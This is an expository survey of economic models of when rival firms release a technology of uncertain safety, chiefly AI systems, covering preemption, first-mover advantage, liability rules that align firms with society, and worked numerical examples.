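# How first-mover advantage and safety risk shape entry timing in two-firm development races

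## The question and the decision of a firm without rivals

In a development race, firms work on the same kind of technology, and the first to reach the market gains an advantage over the rest. Economists began to model such races around 1980, mostly with patents in mind. The problem changes when nobody can be sure before release that the product is safe. A firm with a nearly finished product can release it now, win customers, and learn along with everybody else whether it does harm, or it can keep testing and risk coming second. Driverless cars and AI systems both fit this description, and most of the recent papers are about AI systems.

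In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic gave only a limited set of organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It restricted access because very few human experts could match the model at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company explained that a general release would need safeguards against misuse that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any competitor had yet developed. A public version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, came out in June, less than three months after the restricted one, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

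By November the choice had become harder. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees of Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". A firm that spends an extra month testing loses little if its competitor is testing too, but a lot if the competitor is signing up customers. Because the loss depends on what the competitor does, economists treat the problem as a game.

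### Three decisions behind the word "racing"

People use the word "racing" for three separate choices, and a firm can be careful about one of them while being reckless about another.

One decision a firm faces is when to release its product. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, isolates this decision by assuming that the product improves only with development time, so the firm chooses only the release date. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give each firm two possible release dates, one before and one after a round of testing.

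A firm must also decide how far to push the technology. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance until they choose to stop. The danger in their model comes from building the technology rather than using it. As the leading firm advances, it raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm that stops continues to earn from what it has already built.

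A firm also decides how much safety work to leave out. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses a level of precaution between none and complete, and taking fewer precautions improves its chance of finishing first.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem may not solve another. If a laboratory keeps its strongest model in-house and goes on developing, it postpones the release but makes nobody safer under Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that the hazard arises in development. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, a firm's internal capabilities bring profit and danger only after a lag, when the firm deploys them. That assumption seems right for cars but doubtful for the newest AI models. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including a hack of the company Hugging Face, to unreleased models,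 and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

### Equilibrium, preemption and the advantage of being first

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose two firms would earn 3 each if both waited and 2 each if both released early, while a firm that released early alone would earn 4 and its rival 1. Both firms would earn more if both waited than if both released early, but both waiting is not an equilibrium because either firm could raise its earnings from 3 to 4 by releasing early. Early release by both is an equilibrium because a firm that switched to waiting would drop from 2 to 1. An equilibrium can therefore be worse for both firms than another outcome. Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might gradually reach a bad equilibrium, each reducing its precautions a little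 in response to the other's last cut, until neither gains by cutting further.

Preemption means moving early to arrive before the rival. It differs from impatience because a firm that preempts might have waited if it had no rival.

The first-mover advantage makes preemption worthwhile. Choi and colleagues express it as k, the market share that a firm keeps when its rival enters a period later. At k = 0.5 the order of entry would make no difference, and at k = 0.7 the later firm gets 30 per cent. They give several reasons to expect k to be above 0.5 in AI. Users' questions and corrections supply data that improve the product, which attracts more users. A laboratory whose internal models are good at programming builds its next model faster. Customers who have built a system into their work, or whose assistant has learned their habits, lose something by switching. Choi and colleagues also cite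 the economists Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the data advantage may be weak where rivals can get the same data or where learning soon levels off.

In the patent races modelled by Loury (1979) in *Market structure and innovation*, and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) and Lee and Wilde (1980), firms compete for a stream of rewards that only the first to innovate receives. Each firm decides only once how much to invest, so none can respond to a rival's progress. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), let firms respond and found conditions under which an arbitrarily small head start is enough to preempt everyone else. Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, studied when firms adopt a new technology. A firm that adopts before its rival profits at the rival's expense, while a firm that waits may adopt more cheaply.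 Reinganum assumed that firms commit to their adoption dates in advance. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, dropped that assumption and showed that the threat of preemption then leaves two firms with equal gains. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman added the danger of a disaster in a 2013 report, published as an article in 2016. Since 2025, economists have been combining these approaches. Choi and colleagues and Qi combine release dates with the risk of harm, Fudenberg and Koh combine development with a shared hazard, and Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, have firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much of the pressure to race comes from discounting the future, how much from ignoring the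 danger to others, and how much from the contest for the prize.

### One firm, two periods

Choi and colleagues begin with a firm that has no rival. Its behaviour is the baseline for the rest of the analysis, since haste is due to competition only if a lone firm would not have shown it.

The model has two periods. The technology is either safe or unsafe, and before any test the probability that it is unsafe is λ. A safe product earns the firm a profit of 1 in each period on the market, and all other amounts are measured in units of that profit. An unsafe product always causes a disaster in the period it is released, and the disaster costs the firm a liability of L. Second-period payoffs are weighted by δ relative to first-period payoffs, and a δ above 1 would make sense if the second period represents a long future.

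The firm can release at once. With probability 1 − λ the product is safe and earns 1 now and δ later. With probability λ it fails, the firm pays L and takes it off the market, so the loss occurs only once. The expected payoff is

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL.

Or the firm can spend the first period on internal trials, which economists and engineers call beta testing. It earns nothing meanwhile. A safe product never fails the test, and an unsafe one fails with probability β. If no fault appears, the firm releases in the second period, and its expected payoff is

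δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L].

The remaining option, never releasing, pays zero.

Passing the test makes a product less likely to be unsafe but does not prove it safe. The probability that a product is unsafe after passing is λ(1 − β)/(1 − βλ). With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.75, passing lowers that probability from 40 per cent to 0.1/0.7, or about 14 per cent.

Comparing the options two at a time gives three cut-offs for λ:

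- Releasing now beats testing first if (1 − λ) − λL + δλ(1 − β)L is positive, which means λ below λ₁ = 1/(1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L).
- Testing first beats never releasing if λ is below λ₂ = 1/(1 + (1 − β)L).
- Releasing now beats never releasing if λ is below λ_d = (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + L).

If both periods count equally (δ = 1) and the test detects three out of four unsafe products (β = 0.75), then λ₁ = 1/(1 + 0.75L) and λ₂ = 1/(1 + 0.25L). When the test is this good, these two cut-offs are enough to determine the firm's decision.

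| Liability L | Firm releases now | Firm tests first | Firm never releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ below 0.571 | λ from 0.571 to 0.8 | λ above 0.8 |
| 4 | λ below 0.25 | λ from 0.25 to 0.5 | λ above 0.5 |
| 8 | λ below 0.143 | λ from 0.143 to 0.333 | λ above 0.333 |

If L = 4 and λ = 0.3, immediate release pays 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.2 and testing first pays 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.4, so the firm tests. If λ falls to 0.2, immediate release pays more than testing, 0.8 against 0.6. If λ rises to 0.55, even the tested product loses money on average (0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1), so the firm drops the project.

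The firm accepts these alarming probabilities because L is small. In the middle row, a disaster costs it only four times what a safe product earns in one period. With L = 100, the same firm would release at once only if λ were below about 1.3 per cent, and would give up if λ were above 3.8 per cent.

With L = 4, the cut-offs also make disaster most likely for products that look just safe enough to skip the test. If λ is just under 0.25, the firm releases the product untested, and the probability of disaster is almost one in four. If λ is just above 0.25, the firm tests the product first, which stops three quarters of the unsafe cases and cuts the probability of disaster to about 6 per cent. That probability then rises with λ, but only to 12.5 per cent before the firm stops releasing the product at all.

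### What a firm learns by releasing

With only one period and no test, the firm would release whenever 1 − λ exceeded λL, that is, when λ was below 1/(1 + L). With L = 4, that cut-off is 0.2. In the two-period model, the firm releases immediately for λ up to 0.25, even though it has a fairly good test available. Between 0.2 and 0.25, it knowingly accepts an expected loss in the first period.

The firm releases immediately because a release shows whether the product is safe more accurately than the test does. At λ = 0.22 the firm expects to lose 0.10 in the first period (0.78 earned, less 0.88 in liability), but it then knows at the start of the second period whether the product is safe. If the product is unsafe, a firm that had only tested would still release it a quarter of the time, and the expected cost of that mistake is 0.22 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.22. Avoiding that cost more than offsets the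 first-period loss, so immediate release is better than testing by 0.12.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made much the same case in public. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, quote an interview in which he accepts that the risks are real and says that the only appropriate way to address them is to "ship product and learn". Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, makes a similar argument for society as a whole, finding that if regulators can learn about harms only from real-world use, this generally favours faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, are more cautious and conclude that it is best to adopt gradually and speed up later. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how society learns about the risk.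 In Acemoglu and Lensman's model it learns as time passes, whether or not it adopts faster, so society loses less by waiting.

The learning argument depends heavily on harm showing up promptly and on withdrawal ending it. Choi and colleagues note that the information from a release is worth nothing to a firm that cannot withdraw its product. An AI model whose files anyone can download and copy is plausibly such a product. Without withdrawal, an unsafe product costs L in both periods, and the cut-off for immediate release becomes 1/(1 + (1 + δβ)L). For L = 4 in the running example, it drops from 0.25 to 0.125. Guerreiro and colleagues also allow short-run harm to differ from long-run harm, and a firm that sees nothing wrong in its first year may not have waited long enough.

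Guerreiro and colleagues also treat a limited release as a form of testing. Their single developer can give the product to a limited number of users, and the chance of learning anything rises with that number. The chance equals (μ/κ)^α, where μ is the number of users, κ is the number that would make learning certain, and α is below 1. If α is one half, a trial with a hundredth of κ yields information 10 per cent of the time, and a trial with a quarter of κ does so half the time. Small trials therefore yield more information per user than large ones, but are still quite likely to miss the problem. The economists say that when they first presented this work, people often found it implausible that firms would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing as an example of such a restriction.

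### Tests too weak to matter

A test is useful to the firm only if it is fairly accurate. If L = 4 and δ = 1 as before, but the test detects only 40 per cent of unsafe products, testing first is profitable only for λ below 1/(1 + 0.6 × 4) = 0.294, whereas immediate release is profitable up to 0.333. Immediate release is also more profitable than testing at every λ where testing would be profitable. The firm therefore never tests, and it releases immediately when λ is below 0.333 and never releases when λ is above it.

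Choi and colleagues place the dividing line at β* = δ/(1 + δ). One way to see why is to look at the risk at which immediate release just breaks even, so that λL = (1 − λ)(1 + δ). Substitute this into the payoff from testing first and it becomes

δ(1 − λ)[1 − (1 + δ)(1 − β)],

which is positive only if β is above δ/(1 + δ). When it is positive there are risks at which the firm would rather test than release or quit. When it is negative there are none. With δ = 1 a test must detect more than half of the unsafe products to be of any use, and with δ = 3 more than three quarters. The bar rises with δ because the more the second period is worth, the more it pays to enter it with certain knowledge, and only a release provides that.

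Liability does not appear in the formula for β*, so a regulator who raises L will make the firm shelve more products but will never get it to adopt a test that falls short of β*. A better test makes the firm more cautious with some products and less cautious with others. When β rises from 0.4 to 0.75 at L = 4, the firm tests products with λ between 0.25 and 0.333 instead of launching them directly. It also tests products with λ between 0.333 and 0.5, which it would have abandoned, and releases those that pass.

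A firm without rivals may also wait for reasons unrelated to safety. In Qi's model, time is continuous, the product improves at a diminishing rate, and a lone firm releases when the product's value is growing at the firm's discount rate, r. For a product whose quality after t years is 1 − e^(−γt), that date is (1/γ) ln((γ + r)/r). With γ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the firm waits about 3.6 years and releases at 83 per cent of the best attainable quality. Harm to the public falls as quality rises, but the firm does not take this harm into account when choosing its release date, so an observer could easily mistake its commercially motivated delay for caution.

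### The liability that would align the firm with society

The firm counts its own profit and its own liability. Society also gains what consumers gain, an amount C in each period that a safe product is on the market, and bears the whole harm D, of which L is only the part that the firm pays. Choi and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with 1 + C in place of the profit of 1, and D in place of L. For society, immediate release is worth

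(1 − λ)(1 + δ)(1 + C) − λD.

Divide this by 1 + C and the result is the firm's own payoff, with D/(1 + C) where L used to be. The same division works for the option of testing first. A firm whose liability is

L = D/(1 + C)

will thus make society's choice at every level of risk and for every test. If its liability is lower it releases too readily, and if its liability is higher it is too cautious.

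Making the firm pay for all the harm it causes is right only if C is zero. Suppose C = 1 and D = 8, so that consumers gain as much as the firm does and the formula gives L = 4. If the law makes the firm pay only 1, then at λ = 0.55 it releases at once and expects to earn 0.35, while society expects to lose 2.6 and would have preferred no release. If the firm must pay the full 8, then at λ = 0.4 it abandons the product. Society would have gained 0.4 on average from a release after a clean test, but half of the benefit would have gone to consumers, and the firm has no reason to take a risk for them.

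The formula is hard to use in policy because nobody has good figures for C or D when the disaster has never happened. Even with perfect figures, the central problem in Guerreiro and colleagues' paper would remain, which is that developers and regulators may disagree about the risk, and a regulator cannot see what a developer believes. Suppose L is still 4, the regulator thinks λ is 0.4, and an optimistic developer thinks it is 0.1. The developer releases at once, although the regulator would want a test. This developer would test only if L were above 12. But a second developer, who agrees with the regulator that λ is 0.4, would respond to an L that high by abandoning a product that society wants tested and, if it passes, released, so no single L suits both developers. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that charges based on harm, whether expected or actual, generally fail in this situation.

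The best level of liability also depends on the length of the testing period. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) considers a technology that attackers could misuse, and a period when selected users have access but attackers do not. Full liability can be best if that period is long enough. But a long period also delays access for everyone else, so a shorter one with partial liability may be better still.

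The analysis so far concerns a firm without rivals. Choi and colleagues show that competing firms can release too early even under a liability rule that would lead a lone firm to release at the right time, because each could lose customers by waiting.

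## Why an advantage for the first firm brings release dates forward

At every date, each firm compares the payoff from releasing first with the payoff from letting its rival go first and then following at the best moment. Neither firm hurries while following has the higher payoff. Once leading has the higher payoff, each firm wants to release just before the other, so the first release moves earlier until the two payoffs are equal.

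Qi's model makes both payoffs easy to calculate. In Qi's own example the discount rate is again 0.1 but γ is 1, so the product improves twice as fast as in the previous section, and its quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t). If a firm had the whole market to itself, a release at date t would be worth

f(t) = e^(−0.1t)(1 − e^(−t)).

This value peaks at t = ln 11, or about 2.40 years, when quality has reached 91 per cent of its ceiling and the release is worth 0.715.

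Now suppose two firms develop the product at the same speed. The first to release keeps the share k, however short its lead. A leader that releases at t earns k × f(t). The follower then has nobody left to preempt, so it releases when a lone firm would, at 2.40, and earns (1 − k) × 0.715.

With k = 0.7, the payoff at 2.40 years would be 0.501 from leading and 0.215 from following, so both firms would like to lead then. But if one plans to, the other can take the larger share by releasing a day earlier, with almost no loss of quality. The first firm would then do better to release a day before that. The same reasoning applies at every date back to 0.38 years, where the payoff from leading is also only 0.215. Before that date, a firm would rather release second. The first product therefore reaches the market at 32 per cent of the best attainable quality.

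For other values of k, the first release comes when f(t) reaches 0.715 × (1 − k)/k. Qi's example also includes harm to the public, equal to the square of the product's shortfall in quality. A product at 91 per cent quality does harm of 0.09², or about 0.008.

| Leader's share k | First release (years) | Quality at first release | Harm from first release | Each firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no advantage) | 2.40 | 91% | 0.008 | 0.358 |
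| 0.51 | 1.67 | 81% | 0.035 | 0.350 |
| 0.55 | 1.05 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.322 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 51% | 0.24 | 0.286 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 32% | 0.46 | 0.215 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 18% | 0.67 | 0.143 |

An advantage of one percentage point brings the first release forward by almost nine months and more than quadruples the harm. The effect is this large because the value of the product changes slowly near its peak. Releasing at 1.67 years instead of 2.40 loses only 4 per cent of that value, and a firm gains the same 4 per cent by taking 51 per cent of the market instead of 49. Further increases in k have less and less effect on the date. Going from 0.7 to 0.8 brings the first release forward by only about two months.

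The last column shows what Fudenberg and Tirole called rent equalization, where "rent" means the extra profit from a favourable position. The leader earns no more than the follower because releasing too soon cancels the whole gain from its larger share. A bigger first-mover advantage reduces what both firms earn. With k = 0.7, their combined earnings are 40 per cent lower than if both had waited until 2.40 and split the market. Fudenberg and Tirole showed that earnings need not be equal when there are more than two firms.

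If harm counts one for one against the product's value, the socially optimal release date in Qi's model is 2.64 years. A lone firm releases 0.24 years too early because it ignores the harm. With two firms and k = 0.7, the first release is 2.26 years too early, so competition accounts for nearly nine tenths of the gap. That share depends on harm falling as steeply as Qi assumes. If even a mature product were dangerous, a lone firm's date would be much further from the optimum.

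### Only one firm releases early

Qi's conclusion that both firms release at the early date cannot be right. If both released at 0.38, they would split the market and earn 0.153 each, but either could earn 0.215 by waiting until 2.40. The same objection applies for every k above one half, because at the date where leading and following pay the same, sharing the market pays less. Qi's own first lemma rules out a joint release before 2.40. When Qi lets one firm develop faster than the other, the faster firm leads and the slower one follows at its own best date.

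When the firms are identical, in equilibrium one releases at 0.38 and the other at 2.40. Hoppe (2002) explains in a survey of the field, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, that each firm is equally likely to be the leader in Fudenberg and Tirole's solution. Both positions have the same payoff, so neither firm prefers one to the other.

The correction makes the outcome look much less bad for society. Qi measures welfare as the value of both products minus the harm they do. For k = 0.7, Qi finds welfare of −0.59, against a best possible 0.71, but the −0.59 assumes that both products are immature. With one immature product and one mature one, the same formula gives 0.06. The formula also assumes that each product has half the market, and with the actual shares of 70 and 30 per cent, welfare is −0.02. Competition therefore still destroys all or nearly all the benefit, but it no longer does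 much more harm than good.

In the corrected model, the two releases are two years apart when k = 0.7, and a larger advantage widens the gap. This undercuts Qi's inference from joint release that rival AI models should appear in clusters. Qi cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models within about two weeks, but this mechanism alone did not cause that cluster, which is therefore no longer evidence for the model.

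### What changes if firms can commit to a date

The firms race only if each can change its plans. If both must commit to their dates at the outset, as in Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology*, the leader keeps its advantage. An example with Reinganum's assumptions, in which a new technology saves costs and becomes cheaper to adopt over time, shows how much this commitment matters.

Suppose each firm earns 4 a year with the old technology. A firm that adopts alone earns 8 and pushes its rival down to 3, and once both have adopted, each earns 5. Adoption costs 50 today, the cost falls by 10 per cent a year, and the discount rate is also 10 per cent. The first adopter adds 4 a year to its profit and the second adds only 2, so the second firm does better to wait for a lower cost. If the firms commit to dates in advance, one adopts after 9.2 years and the other after 16.1. The leader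 earns 42 in present value and the follower earns 38. Reinganum (1981), in *Market Structure and the Diffusion of New Technology*, stressed that identical, fully informed firms will adopt one after another for purely strategic reasons, even when there are infinitely many firms.

The follower accepts a payoff of 38 because it cannot make the leader adopt later. If the follower adopted just before 9.2 years, the leader would still adopt on its committed date, so the follower would have almost no time alone with the technology and would earn only 36.

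If the firms cannot commit to adoption dates in advance, the one that loses the race waits until 16.1 years, when the cost of adopting is low enough. The first firm earns extra profit until then, so both firms try to be first. This brings the first adoption forward to 2.2 years, when leading and following are both worth 34. Both firms end up worse off than the follower was when they could commit.

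Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from preempting is small enough, both firms adopting together at a late date is an equilibrium, so an advantage does not always start a race in this model. Suppose a firm that adopts alone earns 6.5 a year instead of 8. If both firms wait and adopt together after 23 years, each earns 40.5. A firm that adopted earlier would earn at most 40.1, so neither does. If it adopted alone after year 16.1, the other would follow at once and the lead would be worth nothing. The firms may still race if each expects the other to preempt, in which case the first adoption comes after 6.9 years and each firm earns 37.

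In Qi's model, waiting together is never an equilibrium when k is above one half, because a firm that releases even one day earlier permanently secures the larger share. How well this applies to a real product depends largely on whether a competitor can win back customers by releasing a week later.

Hoppe describes one study, by Genesove, that found firms adopting technology preemptively. It covered American daily newspapers between 1964 and 1967, when many were buying offset presses. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the survivor was less likely to buy an offset press. That fits the theory, because the survivor had no rival to preempt, though a town that had just lost a newspaper may also have been a poor place to invest in printing.

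### When firms would rather come second

If the second firm ends up in the better position, the race becomes a waiting game. In Qi's formulas, setting k = 0.45 gives the leader the smaller share. Releasing first at 2.40 years then yields a payoff of 0.322, while following immediately yields 0.393. Each firm wants the other to go first and has good reason to wait, because following a rival that releases at any time before about 5.3 years still yields more than leading at 2.40.

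Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list four reasons why the second firm might do better: it can copy the leader's research, it knows more about what customers want, it faces clearer regulation, and it has fewer commitments to old equipment and methods. They accept that AI may have no first-mover advantage, but they assume at least a moderate one when they argue that competition tempts firms to neglect safety.

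Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube (2005), in *Innovation timing games*, found that the cost of research can determine whether the first or second firm has the advantage. The second firm has it for new products if research and development are expensive, and for new production processes however much they cost. In the product model, the leader has a monopoly until the follower releases something better. If quality improves over time at no cost, the monopoly is worth more than the better product, so the firms race to release first. If each month of development is expensive, both firms stop developing early and at nearly the same time, so the leader's monopoly is short, while the follower's better product earns money for as long as the market lasts.

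This model of entry timing assumes that customers compare the two products afresh in every period and never stay with the first out of habit. It therefore leaves out one of the main reasons to expect a first-mover advantage in AI. This weakens the case for expecting a waiting game between AI firms because of the very high cost of developing a leading system.

Firms may also wait because the value of the prize is uncertain. Weeds (2002), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied two firms deciding when to start research towards the same patent. They cannot recover their investment or predict how long the research will take to succeed, and the patent's value fluctuates unpredictably. A lone firm would wait past the point where the project first looked profitable, because waiting can keep it from investing just before the value collapses. If the interest rate is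 4 per cent and the patent's value has no trend but a volatility of 20 per cent a year, the firm waits until the project is worth twice its cost.

Competition can remove a firm's reason to wait. If the first firm to invest were certain to win everything, each would invest as soon as the project was worth slightly more than its cost. When the time to success is uncertain, however, the second firm to invest still has a chance of winning, and two kinds of equilibrium are possible. In the first, one firm preempts its rival, which invests later. In the second, both firms hold back and may invest later than a lone firm would.

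Firms hold back because the first investment prompts the other firm to respond sooner. Once a rival is doing research, it might win the patent at any moment, so waiting becomes less valuable. A firm that expects a quick response gains little from going first and starts a costly contest without much of a lead. In the working-paper version, Weeds (2000) compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one breaks away near the end.

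The model describes the start of research, whereas a release brings in customers at once. The model applies best to a release that a competitor with a nearly finished product would answer immediately. Secrecy about how ready the competitor is can also slow the race. According to Hoppe's survey, Hendricks extended Fudenberg and Tirole's model to include uncertainty about the rival's ability to innovate, and found that the first adoption came later and that firms no longer lost the whole advantage of being first by adopting too early. A firm may also have a reason to wait if the rival's release would reveal whether the technology is safe, which a later section covers.

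### How much pioneers have gained in other markets

Firms wait if k is below one half and may race if it is slightly above, so the usual size of the advantage matters. Marketing researchers have collected a lot of data on this, and for a long time they agreed that pioneers do well. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) reviewed the earlier studies. In the database that most of them used, pioneers had an average market share of 29 per cent. Among consumer goods, early followers had 17 per cent and late entrants 12 per cent. A separate study of consumer brands found that the second brand to enter had a market share 71 per cent as large as the first brand's.

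For two firms, that last figure implies k = 1/1.71, or about 0.58. In Qi's example, the first release would then come after 0.80 years, one-third as long as a lone firm would take.

Golder and Tellis thought these studies overstated pioneers' success, mainly because the databases left out firms that had failed. The studies also relied on one person in each firm to say whether it had been a pioneer, and 52 per cent of firms in the main database said they had. Over time, a successful firm may come to believe it was a pioneer even if it wasn't. So Golder and Tellis used published records from the period to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and counted only the first firm to sell a product as the pioneer.

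Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and their average market share was much lower than in the earlier studies. The firms that led their markets during early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. In mainframe computers, Remington Rand was the pioneer and sold a Univac to the US Census Bureau in 1951. IBM made its first sale in 1953 and dominated the market by 1955. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) report that by Golder and Tellis's count, pioneers led only 4 of the 50 categories. In the older database, 70 per cent of market leaders were pioneers.

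In a well-known list from 1983, 19 of the 25 brands that had led their categories in 1923 were still in first place. This shows that leadership can last, but it is weak evidence that entering first produces leadership, because the list includes only brands that were already leading in 1923.

Followers also fail, so the high failure rate of pioneers does not prove that they are at a disadvantage. Golder and Tellis cite a study of Iowa newspapers from 1836 to 1976 in which first and second entrants survived equally long when the failed markets were included. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each firm has an even chance of failing, independently of the other, and that a lone survivor takes the whole market. If the pioneer gets 58 per cent when both survive, its expected market share is 40 per cent and the follower's is 35. This is like reducing k from 0.58 to 0.53 in Qi's model, which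 delays the first release from 0.80 to 1.30 years, but the firms still race.

Some of the measured advantage may not come from timing. Golder and Tellis mention two studies that suggest pioneers do well partly because better firms tend to enter first. If so, a mediocre firm that rushed to be first would gain less than the average measured advantage.

The first firm's advantage also depends on the length of its lead. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* covers 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods and finds that surviving pioneers keep a larger advantage when the next firm took longer to enter. Second entrants needed more than two decades to eliminate that advantage. But Qi's model gives the leader the same share whether the follower arrives one day or two years later. If a very short lead earns almost nothing, a firm has less reason to release one day before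 its rival, though it may still want to release a year before.

The follower in Qi's model also gains no customers by having a better product. When k is 0.7, the leader keeps 70 per cent of the market with a product at 32 per cent of the best attainable quality, even after its rival releases one at 91 per cent. Real customers are less loyal. Shankar and colleagues studied 13 brands in two categories of medicines and found that innovative late entrants could outsell the pioneer. If customers care about quality, Qi's release dates for high values of k are probably too early.

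### How large the advantage may be in AI

The three sources of advantage that Choi and colleagues identify for AI do not all reward an early release. A strong internal model helps a laboratory build the next one even if it is never released, and releasing it adds to that benefit only by bringing in money. This source of advantage therefore probably has little effect on when a laboratory releases a model, though it matters a great deal for how fast the laboratory chooses to develop.

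User data depend on release, but sources disagree about how soon extra data stop being useful. Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021), which draws on work by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, compares data with ordinary network effects. A new subscriber makes even a large telephone network a little more useful to everyone else, whereas a product that has already learned most of what it can from its users gains almost nothing from one more. Choi and colleagues cite a Portuguese competition authority report that stresses unusual requests, which developers find hard to anticipate before release. If these requests matter, a model can keep learning from new users for much longer.

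Competitors may also be able to get the same data elsewhere, a doubt that Choi and colleagues take from Hagiu and Wright's *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* (2025). *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), published by the free-market Mercatus Center, goes further and calls the fears about data in generative AI unjustified and overstated, as part of an argument against early antitrust action.

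Switching costs may be the strongest of the three. In slides on data and competition, Hagiu distinguishes learning that improves a product for everybody from learning about one user. A language model that a company has customised improves as employees use it, and none of that improvement carries over to a competitor's model, so the company would lose more by switching the longer it stays. Hagiu asks how easily a business could move from ChatGPT Enterprise to Anthropic's equivalent, and whether a right to take its data along would help. A person who asks a chatbot occasional questions would lose much less by switching. An early release could therefore be worth more in the business market than in the consumer market, and Qi predicts earlier releases in the business market for this reason.

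The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data up to April 2026, measures competition between AI models by tracking which developers offer the best performance at a given price. Over three years the number of developers doing so rose from two to eight, and a model typically stayed in this group for only a few months. The number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by almost 80 per cent.

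These figures show that customers have had frequent reasons to switch, but not how many did. A developer can lose the technical lead and still keep its customers. The OECD notes that data on market shares are hard to get, and it expects first-mover advantages to remain a risk. Companies are integrating AI agents more deeply into their computer systems, and the security work this requires could make switching more expensive. Large technology firms can also bundle their models with products that customers already use.

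Suppose a lead in AI is temporary, so that the first firm has 70 per cent of the market for one year and half of it after that. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the first year accounts for less than a tenth of the market's long-run value, so the lead is worth about as much as a permanent share of 52 per cent. In Qi's example, even this small advantage would bring the first release forward from 2.40 years to about 1.46.

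The calculation assumes that one release serves the firm indefinitely. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which firms compete to stay ahead. If a new model replaces the old one within a year, that first year is most of the old model's commercial life, and the firm would time its release as though k were close to 0.7.

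## When two firms both release before they should

In Qi's model, only one of two identical firms releases an immature product, and the other waits until its own is ready. In the model of Choi and colleagues, both firms can release too early. Their model has only two release dates, so a firm cannot release just before its rival, and releasing at the same time as the rival can pay more than letting it go first.

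### Two products that may fail together

As in the one-firm model, each product is unsafe with probability λ. The firms build their products in similar ways, so the products tend to be safe or unsafe together, and ρ measures how strongly. The probability that both are safe is

(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ).

When λ = 0.55 and the products have nothing in common (ρ = 0), both are safe about 20 per cent of the time, both are unsafe about 30 per cent of the time, and only one is safe in the remaining half of cases. At the same λ, if the products are effectively identical (ρ = 1), both are safe 45 per cent of the time and both are unsafe 55 per cent of the time.

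The firms decide simultaneously whether to release in the first period. A firm that releases alone has the whole market, so it earns 1 if its product is safe and loses L if it is not. If both release, each has half the market and half the gain or loss, so it earns 1/2 if its product is safe and loses L/2 if it is not. By the end of the period, everybody knows whether the released products were safe, and the unsafe ones leave the market.

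A firm that released a safe product early keeps the share k of the second-period market if its rival enters only in that period. Firms that entered in the same period split the market equally, and a firm whose rival has dropped out gets all of it. Choi and colleagues say that part of k may be a premium customers pay for a product with a safety record.

Suppose for now that tests are perfect (β = 1), so a firm that waits releases its product only if the product is safe. A firm then learns nothing from an early release that it could not learn from a test, which removes the reason a lone firm had for skipping the test. The firm also has no reason to wait and watch what happens to its rival, although watching the rival matters a great deal once tests are imperfect. A firm therefore releases early only to gain customers.

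### The two incentives to release early

A firm that releases alone in the first period expects to earn, in that period,

E = (1 − λ) − λL.

Choi and colleagues assume that E is negative. A lone firm with a perfect test would then always test first. Two firms maximizing joint profit would do the same, because releasing early changes their joint profit by E.

Against this loss, each firm sets the gain from preemption,

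G = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − 1/2).

The product (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ) is another way to write the probability that both technologies are safe. It appears because an early start has value only if the firm's own product survives and there is a rival to keep out. The last factor is the extra market share, and δ is the weight on the second period.

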